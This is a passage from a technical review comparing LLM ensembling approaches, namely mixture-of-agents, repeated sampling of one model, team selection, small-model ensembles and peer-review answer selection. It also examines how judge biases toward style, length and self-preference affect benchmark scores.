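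Li and colleagues studied the question outside chat, using three small open models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B is the best of the three on MMLU, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, and Qwen2-Math-7B on the competition problems in MATH. They tested 13 mixtures of six candidates, all with Qwen2-7B as the fuser. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

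| Setup | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's best model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Highest-scoring mixture on that task | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Samples from the task's best model, fused by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Samples from the task's best model, fused by the same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Sampling the best model repeatedly beat every mixture on all three tasks, though only by 0.1 points on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture did worse than one answer from the right specialist. Repeatedly sampling the specialist didn't help much on MATH. The score fell by a point when Qwen2-7B fused the samples and rose by 0.2 when the specialist fused them.

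The abstract reports an average gain of 3.8% over mixing on these tasks. That figure compares the last row of the table with the single mixture that had the best average. Self-MoA could therefore change its proposer and fuser to suit each task, while the mixture could change neither. With Qwen2-7B as the fuser for both, the lead is 2.7 points. If the mixture can also vary by task, as in the table, the lead falls to about 1.6 points.

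### How much quality is diversity worth?

Li and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature as well as the mixture, which gave them about 70 sets of candidates per task. For each task they fitted a straight-line formula:

t = α · q + β · d + γ

Here t is the accuracy of the fused answers, q is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the candidates, and d is the diversity of the candidates. The researchers rescaled q and d so that one unit of each is one standard deviation across the sets they tested. The constant γ is the value of t when q and d are both average.

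They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. One fills a table K with the similarity between every pair of answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, divides it by the number of answers n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. Then

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ · ln λ )

Six identical answers score 1 and six completely dissimilar ones score 6. Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 have eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a score of 1.65.

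| Task | α (quality) | β (diversity) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 ± 0.18 | 1.84 ± 0.18 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 ± 0.46 | 1.42 ± 0.46 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 ± 0.42 | 2.84 ± 0.42 | 0.76 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula explains. Both coefficients are positive on every task, so diversity helps when quality stays the same, but quality has a larger effect. Suppose a builder replaces some varied candidates with samples from the best model, raising quality by one standard deviation and lowering diversity by one. The formula predicts a gain of 3.1 points on CRUX and 0.7 on MMLU.

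These coefficients describe only this pool of models. The three specialists range from 28% to 50% correct on CRUX, so a standard deviation of quality is a large difference here. In a pool of evenly matched models it would be small, and diversity could easily matter more.

The fit improves on two tasks if the formula gives more weight to the stronger candidates. One version of q starts from the best model's accuracy, q₁, and subtracts a penalty:

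q = q₁ − ( average of √(q₁ − qᵢ) )²

For three candidates from a model with 60% accuracy and three from one with 50%, the plain average is 55, but this measure gives 57.5. Using it instead of the average raises R² to 0.88 on MMLU and 0.75 on CRUX, which suggests that the fuser gives less weight to weak candidates. On MATH, it lowers R² to 0.72. Li and colleagues think Qwen2-7B is too weak at maths to recognise the better solutions. This is plausible, since the model solves only 54% of the problems itself.

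### Where mixing won

Mixing should do best when no single model is best at everything. Li and colleagues tested this case by combining MMLU, CRUX and MATH, assuming that the system doesn't know which task a question comes from. DeepSeek-Coder has the best average of the three models, and six samples from it scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures beat that, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 did worse. When the researchers reweighted the tasks so that CRUX, with its wide spread of scores, didn't dominate, the larger lead grew to 0.7 points, which is still small for a test designed to favour mixing. A system that could tell the tasks apart and sample the best model for each would score 62.73%.

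A second test used two models with nearly equal MMLU scores, Qwen2-7B at 66.2% and Llama 3.1 8B at 66.4%. Qwen2-7B fused the samples each time. It scored 69.0% with six of its own samples, 70.7% with three from each model and 71.3% with six from Llama. Mixing was therefore better than sampling only Qwen but worse than sampling only Llama. As with Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, the fuser did best with another model's samples, so the best Self-MoA setup here also used two models.

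Mixing had its clearest success in the sequential version of the method, Self-MoA-Seq. A fuser can only read as many answers as fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. (Gemma 2's window held four.) Self-MoA-Seq works through any number of samples in steps:

1. The model fuses a first batch of samples into one answer.
2. The next prompt has six slots. Three hold copies of that fused answer, and three hold new samples. The repetition makes the model lean towards what it has already written.
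3. The model fuses these into a new answer, and step 2 repeats until the samples run out.

This did at least as well as fusing all the samples at once, but going from 6 to 30 samples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Li and colleagues also added answers from a second model to 30 Qwen2-7B samples on MMLU. Adding Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by about two points, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which is five points weaker than Qwen2-7B on this task, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. They don't report a control with the same number of extra Qwen samples, but extra samples had stopped helping reliably by then, so most of the gain probably came from Llama.

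The size of the quality gap may also explain why Archon's results favoured mixing. Its pool was newer than MoA's and included Llama 3.1 405B, so WizardLM's lead was probably smaller. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 405B was far better than the rest, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that taking more samples from it worked better than adding other models.

Another comparison in Archon's data favors mixing models. On Arena-Hard, fusing answers from eight open models gained 8.7 points over the best of them, while fusing ten samples from GPT-4o, which starts from a similar score, gained 1.6. The fusers differed, so this is suggestive at most. Archon's results also depend on fusion. A ranker that only chose among different models' answers scored 3.0 points lower on average than a system using ten samples from the best model.

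The best evidence for mixing strong models is probably the six-point drop that Khairi and colleagues saw when DeepSeek-V3 supplied all the candidates.

### How many independent answers do six models give?

Different models help less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose n models each estimate a number, every model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

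(σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With m fully independent models it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

For six models with r = 0.6, m = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5, so they are equivalent to 1.5 independent models. Adding more barely helps, because m can never exceed 1 / r.

| Models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
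| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The last column is close to what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with r = 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

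*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap for far more models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the formula. The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For typical models from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, six models are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

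Picking models from different companies reduces the overlap only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, and on the Hugging Face leaderboard 7 points more often. Accuracy has a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors on Helm, up from 60%. This suggests that combining the strongest models may help less, though some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then agree on an answer that is actually right.

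Shared errors are the biggest problem for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote was also less accurate because it counted weak and strong models equally. A fuser that reads the models' reasoning might recover some of the correct answers the vote missed, though fusers also tend to favor the majority answer.

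The formula is only a rough guide for fused chat answers because it describes averages of numbers, while a fuser can use a good point that only one candidate makes. Even when the correlation between models is high, mixing them may still be better than sampling one model repeatedly, because samples from one model also share errors, and often more of them.

### Two agents against sixteen

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, argue that this redundancy among samples is the main limit on larger ensembles. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, in areas such as grade-school maths, formal logic and medicine. The agents (copies of a model with their own instructions) either voted or debated for four rounds. None of the tasks was open-ended chat, and no fuser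 wrote the final answer.

The paper's main claim is that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones. With voting, 16 identical agents averaged 65.3%. Four agents from different models scored 67.3%, and two agents that differed in both model and persona (an instruction such as "You are a careful logician") scored 67.7%.

That comparison doesn't settle the dispute over Self-MoA, because the 65.3% is an average over the three models. Wang and colleagues' mixture also beat the average single-proposer system but lost to the one built on WizardLM. Testing Self-MoA's claim would require comparing the mixture with 16 samples from the best of the three models. Using only two agents also leaves out at least one of the three models, so part of the gain may depend on which one is left out.

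Yang and colleagues propose a measure called K* to predict when extra agents will help. It turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and estimates how many different directions the answers cover. The calculation is the same as for the Vendi Score. On ARC, a set of school science questions, voting gave these results:

| Agents | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.20 | 81.3% |
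| Different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Using personas raised K* three times as much as using different models did, but it hardly changed accuracy. K* measures how different the answers look, and answers can look different without adding new information. K* is therefore a weak tool for choosing models, although it needs no answer key.

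### Choosing models that complement each other

Instead of taking every model or only the best, one can look for a team that works well with a particular fuser. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models five prompts each, which made 40 proposers, and used 400 questions with known answers to pick a team of five. They compared three ways of choosing:

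- Model-first greedy starts with an empty team. In each round it tries adding each model, measures how often the fuser then answers correctly, and keeps the most helpful model with its best prompt. This takes 8 × 400 × 5 = 16,000 fuser calls.
- Oracle-surrogate greedy first measures how often the fuser is right when none, one, two and so on up to five of its candidates are right, which takes 1,200 calls. It then looks for a team whose numbers of correct answers suit that pattern.
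- Truth-prediction greedy trains a small statistical model to predict the right answer from the team's answers alone. It needs no fuser calls.

The results below are percentages of correct answers. CLadder is a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The "reduced" columns show results without the strongest model.

| Candidates | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro, reduced | CLadder | CLadder, reduced |
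|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposers | 72.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| Best model, five prompts | 72.2 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Five most accurate proposers | 74.6 | 66.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Model-first greedy | 73.8 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| Oracle-surrogate greedy | 76.5 | 68.7 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 75.5 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 76.1 |

Model-first greedy gains the most on the reduced MMLU-Pro, where its team scores 71.1%, against 68.7% for all proposers and 66.4% for the best model. With the strongest model back in the pool, the team's lead over the best model shrinks to 1.6 points, and taking the five most accurate proposers works slightly better. On CLadder, the best single proposer gets 80.3% with one answer, and even the best team improves on that by less than a point.

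Zhang and colleagues also report results on competition maths, where the best-model approach scored 34.9% and model-first greedy 65.4%. This is a poor test of repeated sampling because the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solves 46% to 50% of the problems alone, so fusing its answers with the much weaker Aya Expanse 32B made them worse. The appendix also lists scores for the best-model approach of 35.1% with a team of three and 76.6% with a team of four, although they write that its score doesn't depend on team size.

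Mixing models can help even when it doesn't raise the candidates' average accuracy, because it changes how correct candidates are spread across problems. Repeated samples from one model tend to be all right or all wrong, while different models more often split. Farmanfarmaian's small fuser, described earlier, solved 15.5% of problems when none of its four candidates was right and 88.7% when two or more were. At those rates, it would solve about 52% of problems if all four candidates were right on half of them and wrong on the rest. It would solve about 89% if exactly two were right on every problem, although average candidate accuracy would still be 50%. Real ensembles fall between these extremes, and a fuser that needs a clear majority would gain much less from a split.

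All three selection methods need questions with known answers. For chat, a judge could grade each model instead, but this worked badly even on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-5.2 graded the proposers and Zhang and colleagues took the top five, the team scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.4% for all the proposers together. The team chosen using grades from Aya, a much weaker judge, scored 71.0%.

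In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of rules for selecting teams of four from pools of 10 and 32 models. They tested the teams on grade-school maths (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and short programming problems (MBPP), and concluded that rules based on observed abilities are the safest default. The table shows some of their results for the pool of 10, when LLM-Blender ranked and fused the answers. The models in this pool are all versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different training.

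| Team | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no team | 65.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| Random four | 59.8 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Four highest individual scores | 73.9 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Most different descriptions | 48.5 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| Most different measured abilities | 69.1 | 56.2 | 36.3 |

None of these rules works across all three tasks. Choosing models with very different descriptions gave the best result in the table on two tasks but scored 17 points below the best single model on the third. The rule based on measured abilities did well on maths but scored almost 11 points below the single model on programming. Cao and colleagues didn't test four samples from the best model, so their results show that the choice of team matters a great deal, but not that a team beats repeated sampling. Anyone building an ensemble for chat would have to test both a mixed team and repeated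 sampling, with the intended fuser, on prompts like the ones it will receive.

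## How well do ensembles of models under about 12 billion parameters do?

The open ensembles that beat GPT-4o in 2024 mostly used models with 70 billion parameters or more, which few people can run at home. Models with up to about 12 billion parameters fit on a single consumer graphics card. Ensembles of these smaller models can also beat their best member, but they need a different design because small models are much better at ranking answers than at fusing them.

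### MoA with four small models

Wang and colleagues repeated their MoA experiment with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. All four generated candidate answers, and each served in turn as the fuser. The table compares each model's score on its own with its score after two rounds of fusing. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Fuser | AlpacaEval 2.0, alone → fusing | Arena-Hard, alone → fusing | MT-Bench, alone → fusing |
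|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5 → 56.8 | 40.6 → 47.8 | 8.49 → 8.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 → 33.3 | 28.0 → 36.6 | 8.34 → 8.49 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 16.6 → 28.9 | 12.6 → 23.2 | 7.64 → 7.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 → 28.0 | 16.3 → 24.1 | 7.59 → 8.17 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 57.5 | 79.2 | 9.19 |

The Gemma ensemble's 56.8% on AlpacaEval is comparable to GPT-4o's score, as Wang and colleagues say, but on Arena-Hard the ensemble is 31 points behind GPT-4o. It beats the original GPT-4 on both benchmarks, but so does Gemma alone.

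Every fuser improved on its own answers. Qwen gained the most on AlpacaEval, 12.4 points, but still finished almost 20 points below Gemma alone. Llama and Mistral also finished well below Gemma, so with these four models, fusing makes sense only if Gemma does it. Even then, tuning helped more than fusing, since the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B that Li and colleagues used for Self-MoA scored 72.4% and 76.7% with a single answer.

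### Ranking works, fusing doesn't

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Archon's parts on ten open models with around 7 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B was not among them.

| Setup | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 15.7 | 41.0 | 18.3 | 76.2 | 46.1 | – |
| Ten samples from it + ranker | 16.5 | 43.2 | 18.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 | +1.6 |
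| Ten models + ranker | 22.4 | 48.2 | 25.6 | 81.5 | 52.9 | +6.7 |
| Ten models + fuser | 14.3 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 73.2 | 45.2 | −1.5 |
| Ten models + ranker + fuser | 15.9 | 41.2 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 | 0.0 |
| Ten models + critic + fuser | 10.5 | 38.4 | 16.5 | 71.4 | 42.5 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 44.7 | 57.5 | 48.1 | 88.0 | 63.6 | – |

The MT-Bench scores are win rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Arena-Hard scores apparently are too. The paper's text reports an average gain of 7.5% over the best 7B model, while the best setup in the table gains 6.7 points across these five benchmarks.

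Ranking ten models' answers was the only approach that helped much, and adding a fuser after the ranker removed the whole gain. Adding a critic improved fusion with large models but worsened it with small ones on every benchmark. The best system of small models trailed GPT-4o on every benchmark, including by 9 points on AlpacaEval and 22 on MT-Bench.

The ranker also gained about four times as much from ten different models as from ten samples of the best one. Archon found the reverse for large models, where a ranker did better with repeated samples. The results may differ because the small models were closer to one another in quality, or were less likely to fail on the same prompts.

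The two papers seem to disagree about fusing because they use different comparisons. Wang and colleagues mainly compare each fuser's fused answers with the answers it gives alone, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare the fused answers with those of the best model in the pool. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three of the four fusers also fail to beat the best model in the pool.

### Why the fuser is the bottleneck

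Better candidate answers don't help a weak fuser much. In another of Archon's tests, Llama 3.1 8B fused one answer from each of the ten best models in the study. It scored 34.9% on AlpacaEval, lower than the 35.6% that the weakest of those ten models scores alone.

With drafts from Wang and colleagues' four small models, the same Llama scored 29.5% after one round of fusing, so much stronger drafts added about five points. Keeping the small models' drafts but replacing Llama with Gemma as the fuser added 27 points. The comparison uses results from two papers, and the number of drafts differs, but the gap between the two gains is large.

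Most of those 27 points come from Gemma's own writing, since Gemma already leads Llama by 22 points when both answer alone. Unlike a ranker, a fuser rewrites the whole reply, so its weaknesses affect every sentence even when it correctly identifies the best draft.

A weak fuser can also lose facts on questions with short answers. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 75.0% to 57.5% on MixEval when it fused answers from ten models that each score at least 83%. The 57.5% figure may be a misprint, because Llama's score on the harder subset rose from 41.3% to 46.5% in the same test.

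Slightly larger and newer models fuse much better. In *Attention-MoA*, Wen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used five open models. Four have 12 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth, Llama 4 Scout, is larger but uses only 17 billion for each token. On its own, the fuser, gpt-oss-20b, scored 59.1% on AlpacaEval. With plain MoA, it reached 75.1%, nine points above the best member and slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 73.5%. The score rose to 77.4% when the models also criticised one another's drafts and a later step reread the earlier layers' answers. Criticism may therefore start to help at this size, though the rereading could also explain the gain.

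### Small proposers with one larger fuser

If the fuser is the weak part, a larger model could handle the last step while the proposers stay small. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this with large models. Replacing one of MoA-Lite's six proposers with GPT-4o raised the Arena-Hard score only from 71.3 to 73.1, while using GPT-4o as the fuser raised it to 90.3. The 90.3 may include the benefit of an extra layer, because the paper gives identical scores for its three-layer system with GPT-4o.

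The result is quite different on exam questions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) combined the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Proposers | Final fuser | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70B, answering alone | 64.3% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |

The large model scored 11 points lower after reading the small model's answers than it did alone. The small fuser scored less than two points below the large one, so the candidate answers limited performance on these questions more than the fuser did.

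However, the table probably understates how much fusing matters. In the all-70B system, the proposers work in three layers, so they fuse one another's answers twice before the final fuser reads them. If the hybrids had the same layout, the 8B fuser received answers that 70B models had already fused, and the 70B fuser received answers that 8B models had already made worse by fusing. Multiple-choice questions are also easier for a weak fuser, which only has to give the right letter, not write a good reply.

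The closest evidence for chat is that Gemma scored eight points higher when given its own draft and those of three much weaker models. Some of that gain may have come just from rewriting its own draft. Still, weak drafts probably do less harm on open-ended prompts than on exam questions.

A hybrid also saves less computing than one might expect. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to a model's parameters. Suppose four models each write a 500-token draft, and a 70B fuser reads all four and writes 500 tokens of its own. Measured in billions of parameters times tokens, four 8B drafts take 16,000 and the fuser takes 70 × 2,500 = 175,000, for a total of 191,000. With four 70B drafts, the total would be 315,000. The hybrid uses about 40% less computing than the all-large ensemble, but still more than five times as much as one 70B answer, because the large model has to read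 every draft. In return, a model that can already write well gets a varied set of drafts that took less computing to produce. The hybrid is a poor choice for factual questions that the large model could answer by itself.

### Models that mark each other's answers

The other remedy is to drop the fuser. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, introduced LLM-PeerReview, which selects an answer without any training. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It works in four steps:

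1. Each model answers the prompt once.
2. The system shuffles the four answers and places them in a circle. Each model then scores every run of three neighbouring answers, once in order and once in reverse. Every answer appears in three of these groups, so it gets six scores from each model, including the one that wrote it.
3. The system averages the six scores, which reduces the effect of an answer's position, and then combines the four models' averages.
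4. It returns the answer with the highest combined score, unchanged.

With four models, this takes four calls for the answers and 32 for the scoring, although each scoring call only produces three numbers.

The basic version combines the models' scores by averaging them again. The weighted version, LLM-PeerReview-W, estimates how reliable each model is as a judge. For each answer it computes

q(k) ∝ α_k · π_1(k, y_1) · π_2(k, y_2) · …

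Here q(k) is the probability that the answer's true score is k, α_k is how common that score is overall, and π_j(k, y_j) is the probability that judge j gives the score y_j to an answer whose true score is k. The system isn't given the true scores, so it starts with the plain averages as estimates. It uses them to estimate π_j for each judge, uses π_j to update the score estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

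An invented example shows the benefit. Two judges rate answers as good or bad, and half the answers are good. Both judges call 90% of good answers good, but judge A also calls 20% of bad answers good, and judge B calls 80% of them good. If only A calls an answer good, the probability that it is good is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 69%. If only B does, the probability is 12%. A plain average would score the two answers equally.

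The multiplication assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. Models often share mistakes, so the system can be too confident when several judges agree.

| System | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 79.3 | 52.3 | 7.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 64.3 | 26.5 | 10.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.0 | 88.5 | 59.8 | 15.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
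| LLM-PeerReview | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| LLM-PeerReview-W | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

The basic version beats Qwen2.5, the strongest member, by an average of 4.7 points, and the weighted version beats it by 5.1. About three quarters of the gain comes from TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 is the worst of the four models. Using the best single model for each dataset would give an average of 65.9, which the basic and weighted versions beat by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

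On AlpacaEval, the only chat benchmark of the four, the gain was just under three points. These scores are not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures above, because GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against the dataset's own reference answer, with no length correction. With four models of about 14 billion parameters, the score rose much more, from 36.5% for the best member to 46.5% and 47.3%.

The system did better when the judges saw several answers together. On a sample of 200 questions per dataset, it averaged 66.8 when they judged answers in groups of three and 59.7 when they scored each answer separately. Landesberg similarly found that GPT-5 chose better when it compared two answers directly.

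The number of judges mattered less. With Llama 3.1 8B as the only judge, the average was still 66.4, although Llama's own answers average only 53.5. A small model can evidently pick better answers than it can write. The instructions helped, though, and Chen and colleagues wrote them separately for each dataset. For GSM8K, they told the judges to solve the problem first and then check only the final answer. A general chat system would need instructions that work for any prompt.

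### When a program can test the candidates

Selection is easier still when the system can measure which candidate is best. *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested this on MLE-bench Lite, which is a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, not a chat benchmark. The models write programs for tasks such as classifying images or predicting taxi fares, and are scored on how well the programs' predictions match the real answers.

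The DiVE method uses Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 8B, Granite 4.2 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each of 200 rounds, all five models receive the best program so far, notes from the model that wrote it and a list of recent crashes. Each model writes a new version, the system runs all five, and the best one replaces the current program if it scores higher. DiVE has no fuser, but each model can build on the others' ideas.

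| System | Programs written per competition | Share of the starting program's error removed | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1,000 | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 200 | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 8.3% | $0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 200 | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 200 | 41.4% | $1.90 |

In the median competition, the ensemble's final program had 16.7% less error than Llama 3.3 70B's and was 7.1% worse than that of Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, which uses about 10 billion of its parameters at a time. Llama 3.3 70B was a weak baseline on these tasks. It did no better than Llama 3.1 8B in the median competition and removed less than half as much error as Qwen 3.5 9B did alone.

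The ensemble did not significantly beat Qwen 3.5 9B. Its median lead was 5.8%, and it won 13 of 20 competitions. If the two were equally likely to win each competition, a split at least that uneven would occur 26% of the time. The ensemble also wrote five times as many programs. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not give Qwen 3.5 9B 1,000 attempts, so even the small lead may come from the extra attempts.

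*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using rough estimates of unknown quantities. On average, a mixture of five similarly accurate small models had 6.6% less error than teams built from copies of just one of the five, but it was no better than the team built from copies of the best one.

Weak members do little harm in DiVE. Only 9% of Ministral's programs ran, but they produced 21% of the ensemble's total improvement, and the failed programs wasted only some cheap calls. If the models' chat answers were being fused instead, nothing would automatically remove the bad ones.

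Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a second programming task, speeding up code for a simulated chip. None of the five small models improved the code by even 0.01% alone, although their separate runs produced as many programs in total as the ensemble. The ensemble cut the running time by 11.1% with minimal feedback on errors and by 8.3% with detailed feedback. This is better evidence that sharing work between different models helped, but it is only one task with one run per setting. Results on this task can vary widely. The 122B model cut the running time by 30.5% with minimal feedback and not at all with detailed feedback.

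## How much of the gain reflects the judge's tastes?

DiVE's programs can be evaluated by running them. Most chat benchmarks rely on a judge instead, so an ensemble can raise its score either by answering better or by writing in a style the judge favours. Fusion could easily do both, because a fused answer tends to be fuller and more neatly organised than its drafts.

### What judges reward

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured how much different faults lower an answer's score. The researchers took a tuned version of Llama 3 8B that did well on Arena-Hard, introduced one kind of fault at a time into all its answers, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

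| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Plain, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The factual errors would lower a 50% win rate by 6.5 points, and the compression would lower it by 31.5. Some of the loss from compression is fair because extreme compression can make an answer harder to read, although the researchers instructed the model that shortened the answers to keep every factual claim. The small penalty for errors is harder to defend. By these figures, a fuser that adds several useful points and one false one would probably still raise its win rate.

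Feuer and colleagues also had four judges grade each system on five separate qualities as well as overall. Across systems, the style grade had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, completeness 0.96, correctness 0.88 and conciseness 0.11. The style correlation is suspiciously high, and the judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it under "style". Even so, conciseness hardly counted. MoA's fusers are told to write a "comprehensive" and "well-structured" reply, which is close to what these judges liked.

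Judges also favour their own family of models. Dubois and colleagues scored the same systems with three different judges. Mistral Large got 32.7% when GPT-4 Preview was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself, a gain of about 13 points. It also scored the other systems about 7 points higher on average, so roughly 6 of the 13 points look like self-preference. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives 8 or 9 points. All three judges still ranked the systems in the same order.

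This bias should hurt most open ensembles, because AlpacaEval's judge comes from OpenAI and is more likely to favor GPT-4o. The clearest exception is LLM-Blender, whose fuser learned mainly from the same family of models that judged it.

Of the judge's biases, position bias matters least. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024; not the Zheng behind MT-Bench) notes that GPT-4 often prefers whichever answer it reads first, but the judging procedures of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench keep an ensemble from gaining by this.

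### MoA before and after the length correction

Wang and colleagues report both kinds of AlpacaEval win rate for MoA, which makes it possible to see how much length contributed.

| System | Raw | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoA with GPT-4o as final fuser | 78.7 | 65.7 | −13.0 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 62.3 | 51.3 | −11.0 |
| MoA, open models only | 59.8 | 65.1 | +5.3 |
| MoA-Lite, open models only | 57.0 | 59.3 | +2.3 |
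| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 57.5 | +6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 46.1 | 55.0 | +8.9 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 33.8 | 43.9 | +10.1 |

Length does not explain the open system's win over GPT-4o, since the open system leads by 8.5 points before the length correction and by 7.6 after it. The correction raised the open system's score, which usually means that its answers were shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Preview. FLASK's graders found MoA less concise, but GPT-4 Preview is also wordy, so MoA's answers are probably longer than GPT-4o's and no longer than GPT-4 Preview's.

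The version with GPT-4o as the final fuser beats the open system by 18.9 points before the length correction, but by only 0.6 after it. Reading the other models' drafts raised GPT-4o's raw score by 27.4 points, of which only 8.2 remain after the correction. For Qwen1.5-110B, the fuser in the open system, 21.2 of 26.0 points remain. The correction may have discounted some useful content along with the padding, but GPT-4o's drop still casts doubt on its 11-point gain as a fuser on Arena-Hard, because those scores are not corrected for length.

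The correction also determines whether the ensemble beats WizardLM, its best member. WizardLM's win rate is 2.5 points higher than the ensemble's before the correction and 13.8 points lower after it. The ensemble does seem to be better, since it leads WizardLM by 6 points on Arena-Hard, which doesn't penalise long answers. Its true advantage is probably smaller than 13.8 points.

Asking a model for more detail can raise even its length-controlled win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told models to answer with as much detail as possible, Claude 2.1's rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. The more detailed answers may really be better, but MoA's fusers received a similar request and GPT-4o, answering alone, did not. Giving GPT-4o the same request would make the comparison fairer and might reduce MoA's lead by a few points.

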